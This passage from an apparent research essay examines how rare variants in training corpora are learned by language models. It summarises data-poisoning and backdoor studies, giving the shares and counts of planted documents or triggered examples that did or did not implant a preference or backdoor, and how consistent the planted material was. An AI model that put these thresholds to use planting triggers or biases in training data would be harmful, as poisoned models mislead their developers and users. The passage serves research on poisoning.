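If a fixed number of copies is enough for a model to learn a variant, a larger corpus will pass on more of the rare variants. How many more depends on how common each variant is. Suppose the most common variant has share $c$ of the documents, the second $c/2$, the third $c/3$ and so on, roughly as word frequencies do. In a corpus of $D$ documents, the $r$-th most common variant has $cD/r$ copies. If a model needs $k$ copies to learn a variant, it learns the $cD/k$ most common ones, so a corpus 100 times as large passes on 100 times as many. If a variant instead needed some minimum share of the corpus, the number passed on would not change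 with corpus size.

Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share fixed while the corpus grew, which is close to the natural case. At 0.001% of the tokens, their comments raised the preference for the favoured name by 3.0 points in a 65-million-parameter model and by 11.2 points in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The larger model's corpus was 20 times as large, with roughly 10,000 comments instead of 500. If the effect depended only on the comments' share of the corpus, the two increases should have been similar. But the larger model may also have learned more from each comment, and after supervised fine-tuning the increases were almost equal, at 1.8 and 2.3 points.

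### From planted documents to natural ones

Planted documents usually repeat a single association in much the same way. Natural examples of a variant differ in wording, context and emphasis, so a thousand of them may reinforce each other less than a thousand planted ones.

The students that Sumit and colleagues trained without a teacher are good evidence that consistency matters. Each trained on 150 triggered examples, but Llama's selectivity was 0.89 when the trigger always came at the end and 0.03 when its position varied. Gemma's fell from 0.77 to 0.10. Varying the position stopped most of the learning, even though the trigger and the response were identical in every example.

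Variation is less of an obstacle when every document states the same rule. Hu and colleagues wrote their more effective documents in ordinary prose, covering 10,000 topics in 50 styles, and the backdoor also worked for file paths that had not appeared in them. But they used about half a million of these documents, 0.1% of the corpus, and using only 250 had no effect. Graf and colleagues also found that comments written as plain text changed a pretrained model's preferences almost as much as comments laid out as a chat, but each set repeated only 40 questions and answers.

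Natural variants are also more likely to compete with alternatives in the corpus. If the corpus grows but the proportion of documents expressing each opinion on a well-known subject stays the same, a rare opinion won't become the model's usual answer. The model may still express it occasionally, which would be enough for the variant to persist. The count threshold is a better guide for variants that have their own context, such as an unusual phrase or a fact about an obscure person.

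*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to scans of two papers from the 1950s, in which software had mistakenly joined words from neighbouring columns. A translation error from Persian probably helped to spread it. When given passages from the original papers to continue, the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 often did, and so did later models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

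The two companies train their models separately, so the phrase most likely reached them through shared web text. The researchers considered Common Crawl the most likely source. The phrase has also appeared in recent scientific papers, where later crawls can collect it. The later models were larger than GPT-2 and trained on more text, so the case fits the idea that bigger corpora pass on more rare variants. However, the researchers could not inspect the companies' training data, and nobody knows how many copies of the phrase it took for the models to learn it.
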